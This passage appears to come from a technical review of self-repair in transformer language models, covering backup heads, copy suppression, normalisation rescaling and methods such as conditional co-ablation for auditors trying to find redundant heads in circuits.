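The larger models still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the main responding heads in Pythia-12B from adjusting, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. They needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the helpful response in that model, but only one in Pythia-1B. For auditors, this means ablation measures the main heads more accurately in the larger model, but the backups are spread more widely. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the many responses may cancel out, which would explain why the net repair is small, but they haven't tested this.

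Size can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, yet McGrath and colleagues found roughly twice as much repair in it. They ablated whole layers and tracked the logit of one answer on factual prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads and tracked the difference between two names' logits. Only the first measure counts a response that raises both names' logits equally as repair. The scaling result also comes from one templated task and models of at most 12 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's leading models.

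Ahmad and colleagues studied how newer models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Swapping their values for those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably to changes in these neurons, and 52 of those countered the change, which other studies would record as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components were already opposing the neurons in the intact model. Either way, their response did not hide the neurons' importance, because more than half of the preference still disappeared.

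### Does partial repair change which heads count?

Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda point out that if a head has a large direct effect but removing it changes nothing, it is unclear whether the head is irrelevant, or important but other components compensate for its loss.

They still think the problem for circuit discovery is smaller than it looks. A researcher only has to know whether a head is important to decide whether it belongs in a circuit, and heads differ greatly in importance. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the answer's logit and most others add less than 0.05. Even if later layers restore 70% of the loss, ablating the first head still lowers the logit by 0.6, so the head stands out clearly. It would drop out of the circuit only if later layers repaired almost all of the loss or if the head was already close to the cutoff.

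Most of the damage in the larger Pythia models remains visible, which supports this argument. Tan and colleagues reason similarly about Qwen3-1.7B. They accept that backups make the ranking of individual heads noisy, but consider the selected set robust. As a precaution, they combine the results of five versions of their retrieval test and count a head as critical if it matters in any of them.

A small ablation effect may also sometimes accurately reflect what a head contributes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. If the next layer always cancels part of a head's output, the head's direct effect overstates its final contribution, and the smaller effect of removing it may be a better estimate.

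But the argument depends on repair being partial, and on narrow sets of prompts repair can be almost complete or overshoot. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this exception, which is important because researchers usually look for circuits on such prompts. In the three smallest Pythia models, an auditor who judged the main retrieval heads only by the effect of removing them together would conclude that they slightly hinder the task.

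Repair can even reverse the ranking of heads in the best-studied circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored groups of heads in GPT-2 small by how much the right name's lead fell when they replaced each group's outputs with those from another prompt. The backup name movers scored 0.74 and the regular name movers only 0.14. When the researchers averaged over many tests in which they held some later heads at their original values, so that those heads could not compensate, the regular name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

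The order of the layers probably explains part of this reversal, because a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Six of the eight backups come after at least two of the name movers and can respond when those are removed. Only one name mover comes after any of the backups, so there is less left to compensate when the backups are removed.

Importance is also sometimes spread across many heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models that process images and text respond when an image conflicts with what they have learned. One experiment removed the heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 of these heads changed some answers, and 85.5% of those answers did not change when any one head was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

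Self-repair isn't needed to explain those results, since many small contributions could add up to the same effect. Removing individual heads still lowered the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. An auditor who only counted changed answers would miss most of these heads' influence in Qwen-VL, but could notice many of them by measuring the lead.

The argument from uneven importance also covers only heads that work in the intact model. It explains why such a head will usually stay above the cutoff despite repair, but a dormant backup like head B in the toy case falls below the cutoff however unevenly importance is distributed.

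## Why does the rest of the network compensate?

A dormant backup like head B is only one way for a model to withstand the loss of a head. McGrath and colleagues illustrate another with a small formula. One component outputs $x$, which normally equals some signal $u$. A later component adds $f(x, u)$, so the final output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Suppose a researcher ablates the first component by setting $x$ to 0. The output stays the same if $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. The later component is then a spare, which does nothing until the first one fails. The output also stays the same if $f = -x$. In that case the later component always cancels the first, so $y$ is 0 both before and after the ablation. The later component has not taken over the first one's role, because the ablation removed both the signal and its cancellation.

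Both cases have a total effect of zero, but they require different work from an auditor. A spare is a second mechanism that the auditor has to find. Cancellation is an interaction between two components that are both active in the intact model, so the auditor can measure it there.

### Heads that suppress copied words

The best-understood case of cancellation involves the negative name movers, two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right answer in the IOI task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of them, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

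Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to a single token, for each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. When they used the vector for a predicted token as the head's query, the best-matching key belonged to that same token 96% of the time. They then removed everything from the head except these two functions, and the remainder accounted for 77% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

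Copy suppression leads to self-repair because L10H7 responds to what the name movers write. They raise the logit of "Mary", and L10H7 lowers it again. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so "Mary" loses less than expected. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of self-repair due to head $c$ is

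$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

On one task in one small model, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the later heads' combined response.

When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more, but the backup name movers attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore lets the backups attend to the name and copy it. The two kinds of head seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues removed the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from what the name movers passed to later heads' queries, and most backups hardly changed. These backups must respond to something else in the name movers' output, which the experiments did not identify.

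An auditor can find L10H7 in the intact model, where it lowers the right answer's logit, if the search isn't limited to heads that help. But understanding L10H7 does little to reveal the backups. The negative heads can also mask each other's effects. If L10H7 is missing, the word it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted, so the second negative head suppresses it more.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

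Some self-repair occurs even if no later head or neuron changes. The final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head that helps predict the right token usually writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so ablating it tends to shorten the stream. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, so what remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

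Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

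One head in Pythia-160M shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

Across many layers and several models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. On many tokens the rescaling was larger than the head's entire direct effect, so they capped each token's share at 100%. They note that the average could partly mean that rescaling exceeds the head's direct effect in 30% of cases.

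The importance of rescaling also depends on what a study measures. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so its effect on the gap between two logits depends on the size of that gap. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but only 0.07 to the gap between the right and wrong names in the IOI task, which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Studies that measure this gap should therefore find less repair from rescaling than studies that measure a single logit.

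This kind of repair is an artefact of the test, so an auditor has no hidden component to find. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most, or holding the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation.

### Neurons that stop cancelling a head

MLP layers also cancel part of what earlier heads write. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, most of the compensation came from later attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that lowered the top answer's logit less than they had before the ablation.

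Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and trace it to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that depends on the head subtracts $0.7x$, so together they add $0.3x$. If a researcher removes the head and the neuron then stops subtracting, the logit drops by only $0.3x$, and the standard measure records $0.7x$ of self-repair.

A few neurons can have a large effect. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. In Pythia-160M, the most responsive neuron usually had a negative effect on the correct token before the ablation and a less negative effect afterwards, as anti-erasure predicts.

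But the responsible neurons change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly after an ablation, and that many of these changes cancel out. So an auditor can observe this cancellation in the intact model, but can't expect a short list of neurons to cover every prompt.

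### How the mix changes with model size

Gupta and colleagues split the repair on IOI prompts into separate sources with an exact accounting rule:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. They differ because of $R$, the suppression that copy-suppression heads stop applying; $B$, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers; and $N$, the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. $R$ accounted for 0.32 of this and $B$ for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for $N$.

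Release has a rough upper limit, since a head that stops suppressing a name can restore only as much as it was subtracting. In GPT-2 XL, that amount was 0.41 logits. As the researchers ablated more heads, the other components therefore took over most of the repair. With 20 or more heads ablated, they restored at least twice as much as release did.

This limit helps explain why larger models repair less of the damage on this task. In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its final value. In Pythia-12B, they reduce it by only 0.2 logits, or 5%. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same loss of 0.5 logits, release restored about 73% of that loss in the smaller model and just over 10% in the larger one.

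An auditor could use the same reasoning before ablating anything, because the suppression in the intact model gives a rough maximum for how much this mechanism can hide. $B$ has no such limit. It is the net effect of backups that start helping and neurons that stop cancelling. Its attention part was also smaller in larger models, with other heads offsetting about 80% of what release had left unrepaired in Pythia-410M and 9% in Pythia-12B.

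### Why would training produce this?

It is odd that models cope so well with losing heads partway through a computation, since this doesn't happen in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues consider this disproved, because Chinchilla 7B shows the Hydra effect and was trained without any form of dropout.

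Their result shows that self-repair can develop without dropout, but dropout might still strengthen it in models trained with dropout, such as GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. That comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, whereas Pythia uses two separate matrices.

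McGrath and colleagues offer "natural dropout" as an alternative explanation. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates broken components would do better during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. They stress that this is conjecture.

Some robustness can emerge without training for it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers on clean number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers in the test sequences. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, the models still continued about half the sequences correctly. Removing heads from any single layer made little difference to their accuracy on average. However, the models were recovering from damaged input, which Garg and Beck treat as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

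Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer adjusts the draft answer in the residual stream towards the right one. Several heads in different layers might then be able to move a name. The first to do so would also leave a signal in the stream that the name has been moved, and later heads would stay inactive. If a researcher removes the first head, that signal is missing and a later head moves the name.

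Two experiments support this. In one, researchers added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less, and for one head in GPT-2 Medium the drop grew with the amount added. This would be expected if the output signals that the task is complete. In the other experiment, they gave the backup name movers the stream that the regular name movers read, and the backups began to move names.

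Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Some heads contributed more when they read their own output, and the network apparently doesn't compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. The IOI circuit also includes steps that must happen in order, such as the S-inhibition heads directing the name movers, which a single later head couldn't easily redo. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative and suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several heads to perform in turn.

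If this explanation is right, an auditor should expect backup heads mainly for tasks that one head can do with information already in the residual stream. The most likely backups would be later heads that can read the same information.

Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest a related origin for copy suppression. They applied the final unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see how the prediction develops. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of this overshoot. They propose that suppression develops to correct the overshoot, in which case self-repair would be a side effect. However, they only observed the two changing together, which doesn't establish the cause.

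### Layers that correct the layer before

Cancellation isn't limited to the last few layers or to particular tasks. Patrawala and colleagues compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 in some cases. These values are large in magnitude, since two random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Layers further apart did not oppose each other like this.

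Researchers scaled a layer's output between zero and twice its normal size to test whether the next layer responds to it. The next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When the output was scaled to zero, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which would look like compensation in an ablation study. This effect was strongest in the earlier layers.

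The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer's response as linear and examined the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. The next layer cancelled many of these directions almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

They suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this idea, but they found that the pattern is learned. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of pretraining, had begun to appear by 21%, and kept strengthening.

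This mechanism can't explain the best-known cases of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, where the backup name movers are, or in Microsoft's Phi models. The mechanism is also strongest in the first two thirds of a model, while the single-head studies found self-repair mostly in later layers. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence in GPT-2 and Phi to dropout, which is part of both designs. If they are right, dropout discourages this kind of correction, whereas Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout encourages backup heads.

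### Does ablation switch anything on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already oppose a signal in the intact model. If so, ablating the signal merely stops that opposition. They think this one principle explains much of what researchers call self-repair.

An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal in steps. In the true-or-false experiments, they set the steps for each influential neuron by comparing a statement with its partner of the opposite truth value. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, the midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

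$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value.

This scale shows why researchers don't control how much signal a standard ablation removes. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on a true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on a false statement, which doubles it. Replacing the activation with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0 in both cases. Real neurons' activations vary from one pair of statements to the next, so even mean ablation gives different doses on different prompts.

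At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. They did this by swapping in the component's value from the partner statement, computed with the first neuron dosed in the same way, and recording how far the right verdict's lead fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

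The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the first neuron carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is its response to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. According to the fitted line, it reduces the right verdict's lead by 0.79 in the intact model and by only 0.39 at a dose of 0. A researcher who saw just these two states would record 0.40 of self-repair, although the neuron reduced the right verdict's lead in both.

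Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of each component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the test doses lie between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicted the results better. The tests therefore support a smooth, nearly linear response more than the exact law. A spare that switched on only after the signal disappeared would instead produce a flat line and then a bend. Beyond a dose of −1, the measured response levels off.

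Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The proportions may differ for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

The weights partly predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the direction the first neuron writes to matches the directions a later component reads from. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it indicates which components are strongly connected but doesn't give the exact slope.

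Rescaling explained very little here: it could account for at most 4.5% of the change for the leading counterweights in three of the models. This doesn't contradict the 30% estimate from Rushing and Nanda, because ablation usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in a value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters when a researcher deletes a component.

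They also tested the law on the IOI task by varying the output of two name movers in GPT-2 small. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These are five heads that the paper lists as backups, a third name mover, and L10H7. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next largest, which fits its role in copy suppression.

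Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one, the second negative name mover, had a curved response. That head seems to receive the name movers' signal largely through L10H7, and its response became a straight line when the researchers controlled L10H7 as well.

The evidence is still narrow. The main experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts, read at a single answer token, and the IOI test adds just ten heads in a small model. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

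A straight line also doesn't rule out a spare. In the toy case, head B adds nothing while head A is present and 1.8 when A is gone. If B responded gradually as A's signal weakened, it would have an intercept of 1.8 and a slope of −1.8. It would follow the law perfectly and count as a counterweight, yet contribute nothing in the intact model. The sum of intercept and slope, which is the component's contribution at a dose of 1, distinguishes B from the Mistral neuron. This sum is 0 for B and −0.79 for the neuron, so an auditor can detect only the neuron's contribution before any ablation.

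The backup name movers are closer to B, since they contribute little on IOI prompts until the name movers are removed. They can be described as both counterweights and backups. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output suppresses the backups, which attend less to names that have already been copied.

Such heads would be easier to detect if they responded gradually than if they switched on suddenly. Halving A's signal would make B add 0.9, so an auditor could look for heads like B using a mild disturbance that keeps the model closer to its normal operation. The auditor would still have to know to disturb A.

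## Can an auditor find the backup heads?

Most methods for finding circuits score one component at a time in the intact model, where a backup head has little measurable effect. Newer methods either test combinations of heads or remove the main heads and then look for others that have become important.

### Why single-component scores miss backups

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of logic gate to explain the problem. In each, several components (the senders) feed into a later one.

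- In an AND gate, the later component works only if every sender does.
- In an OR gate, one sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender makes its own separate contribution.

A head and its backup form an OR gate. Most circuit searches rely on noising, a form of resample ablation that replaces an activation with one from an altered version of the prompt. Noising finds every sender of an AND gate, since replacing any of them breaks the gate. In an OR gate with two senders, replacing either one changes nothing because the other still works. A greedy search such as ACDC therefore keeps only one of them, as in the toy case.

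Gradient-based estimates do worse. In this analysis they miss both senders, because a small change to one has no effect while the other keeps the gate open.

The usual preference for small circuits makes an auditor even more likely to miss backup heads. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one sender from each OR gate. A search that rewards small size will therefore discard backups even if it finds them.

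To fix this, Chen and colleagues add the reverse test, denoising, which starts from the altered prompt and restores one normal activation at a time. Restoring either sender opens an OR gate, so denoising finds both, but it misses AND gates, where restoring one sender has no effect. They then compare the results of the two tests. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This sorting is reliable only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size.

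In GPT-2 small, almost all the connections into each OR gate of the IOI circuit came from heads that shared the same role, as one would expect of backups. Chen and colleagues also deleted whole circuits from the model on three tasks. Performance fell more when they deleted circuits found by the combined search than when they deleted circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less of the mechanism.

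However, a dormant backup differs from the senders of an ideal OR gate, which are both active on the normal prompt. If a head writes nothing while the main head is working, restoring its normal activation has no effect, so denoising misses it too. Both tests would therefore miss head B in the toy case. Denoising can detect the IOI backups because they write a little on normal prompts.

### The cost of testing combinations

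A brute-force search would find head B. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds on one GPU to ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on 48 prompts. At that rate, testing all 10,296 pairs would take three and a half minutes, all 487,344 triples just under three hours, and every set of four about four days.

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and testing each one once took three minutes. Testing all pairs would take about a day, and all triples about a year. Even in GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups total 11 heads, and there are more than nine quadrillion possible sets of 11.

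Some researchers sample combinations instead. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of heads $H$ from which any $K$ heads are enough:

$$S\bigl((M \setminus H) \cup H'\bigr) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K$$

$M$ is the set of all heads, $S$ is a performance score and $\tau$ is a threshold. The definition builds in redundancy, because a set larger than $K$ passes only if its heads can replace one another. The search first removes five neighbouring layers at a time to find the layers that matter. It then draws random subsets of the heads in those layers and discards the worst subset if its score is below $\tau$.

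Chowdhary and colleagues applied this to grammar and arithmetic tasks in Gemma-9B, with $K = 10$. Their criterion is too loose for an audit. The ten heads had to restore only a quarter of the performance lost when the important layers were removed. The score also measures whether a simple classifier can tell correct examples from incorrect ones using the model's final activations, so a set of heads can pass even if the model never uses that information to answer. Taken literally, the definition also accepts any $K$ heads, since putting all of them back restores the full model.

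### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues (July 2026) avoid most of the combinations by assuming that the auditor already knows the main heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of primary heads, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, it measures how much ablating $u$ changes the logits, once in the intact model and once with all of $S$ already ablated:

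$$\delta_u = z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

Here $z_A$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $A$. The head's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

In the second formula, $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by these probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore a weighted variance. It is 0 for a change that raises every logit equally, because the probabilities stay the same. It also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the answer had a probability of one half, head B in the toy case would score 0.81, and an irrelevant head would score 0.

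The score uses the whole output, so the auditor doesn't need to label the right answers. The scan also takes little compute. It needs two runs per candidate plus one with only the primary heads removed, for a total of 283 runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. A full scan of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes.

To prove that scores of single heads in the intact model can't always do the same job, Gong and colleagues construct a model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, both with an activation of 1. A variable $q$ is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal. The logits are

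$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \bigl[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\bigr]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the push towards the right answer. Head $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating $b$ changes nothing. The derivative with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is also zero. The two heads therefore match on activation, gradient and ablation effect. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$. Ablating $b$ now removes the whole push towards the answer, and ablating $n$ still does nothing.

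They also prove that the change in a head's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary heads. With two primary heads $s$ and $t$, the sum consists of $u$'s interactions with $s$ and with $t$, plus any effect that appears only when all three are missing. The auditor gets the total without testing every subset, but can't tell from it which primary head the backup covers for. Interactions with opposite signs can also cancel in the total.

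### Results on the IOI circuit

Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small reorganises the circuit far more than the output suggests.

| Contribution to the right name's lead | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Lead in the model's output | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups tripled their contribution, adding about 1.1 to the lead. The other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, added slightly more. An auditor who found all eight backups would have explained only about half of the response among the heads. The response was gradual, as the dose law predicts. Halving the name movers' output produced about half of the eventual growth in the backups' importance.

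Gong and colleagues tested the ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time and 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values raised its score to 0.983, because rescaling had made unrelated heads seem more important.

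The top of the list looks worse than these figures. Only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and only six were in the top 20. A variant that divides one effect by the other instead of subtracting placed all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer subtraction, partly because dividing by an effect close to zero is unstable.

Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit that lacked its backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, lower than the published circuit's 0.30. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. Incompleteness here is the difference between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers.

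A low score here doesn't prove that the added heads are the backups. The best result, 0.18, came from choosing eight heads only by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, and just one of the eight was a documented backup.

### Where conditional co-ablation falls short

The method needs the right primary heads. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.43 when Gong and colleagues supplied random heads whose removal did as much damage as removing the name movers, and to 0.36 when they supplied the circuit's induction heads. An auditor who starts from the wrong heads still gets a ranked list and can't tell from it that the starting heads were wrong. The starting set can be incomplete, since one name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

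The heads the method finds are also an imperfect substitute for the documented backups. Removing the name movers together with the documented backups cut the right name's lead by 1.30. When Gong and colleagues instead removed the name movers with the method's top eight heads, the lead on a typical prompt differed from that result by 0.99. With eight random heads, it differed by 1.24, not much worse. The method did better on the full distribution of next-token probabilities, where its divergence from the documented result was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

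Evidence from other mechanisms is even weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt templates for each. They measured each remaining head's repair by holding its output at the original value, so that it couldn't respond, and recording how much further performance fell. The method's scores and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, and for duplicate-token heads it was 0.03. The scores are too loosely related to repair for an auditor to use them to decide which individual heads to trust.

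In eight other models of up to eight billion parameters, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more that the method selected. Removing the selected ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. GradDrop, a gradient-based score computed on the intact model, did just as well, averaging 6.9 times as much. Any head that helps the model continue repeated text can score well on this test, whether or not it was dormant, so the results are little evidence about backups.

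The method can also miss backups that are redundant with each other. Suppose two backups can each replace the primary heads alone. With the primary heads gone, removing either backup has no effect because the other takes over. Both score zero, for the same reason that single ablation missed the first backup. Finding them would require testing pairs again, this time in the damaged model. The IOI backups don't have this problem because each does only part of the work.

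### Correcting the gradients

Gradient methods remain attractive because they score every component at once. Attribution patching (AtP) multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output to estimate the effect of replacing that component. Self-repair distorts this estimate because the gradient combines a head's direct effect with the opposing response of later layers. When the two nearly cancel, an important head looks unimportant.

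GradDrop, part of an improved version of attribution patching called AtP*, repeats the calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the results. If one later layer does most of the cancelling, the head's effect shows up in the run that blocks that layer's gradient. GIM, a separate method, changes backpropagation to account for interactions between components.

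These corrections target heads that are active but masked. They don't change the forward run, where a dormant backup contributes almost nothing. On the IOI backups, GradDrop scored 0.665 and ordinary attribution patching scored 0.650, and none of GradDrop's top eight heads was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues didn't include GIM in the comparison.

Gradients are much better at finding backup heads when the auditor also removes the primary heads. Gong and colleagues computed each head's gradient score before and after removing the name movers, then ranked the heads by the difference.

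| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Direct ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from comparing two states of the model rather than from how the effect is measured. The gradient version could be the practical choice for a model with many thousands of heads, since plain attribution patching needs only one forward and one backward pass in each state.

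Gradient scores also undervalue some heads that aren't backups. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that attribution patching drops some S-inhibition heads from the IOI circuit when it keeps only about 6% of connections. Each of these heads scores low alone, although the circuit depends on them together. Gu and colleagues kept them by using attribution patching only for a first pass that kept more connections, then training on/off masks for those connections. This took 46% less time than training masks for the whole model and gave nearly the same accuracy. They tested it only on IOI in GPT-2 small.

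Gradients can also point an auditor to redundant heads, provided the heads are active. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked the components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated. The two rankings agreed well for reversal (average rank correlation 0.72) but poorly for sorting (0.27).

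In the sorting models, many early heads had large gradients but seemed not to matter. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The combined drop should be compared with the sum of the individual drops. Ye compares it with the average for one head, and so overstates the interaction in describing it as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. The interaction is still large in some models. In one, removing such heads one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

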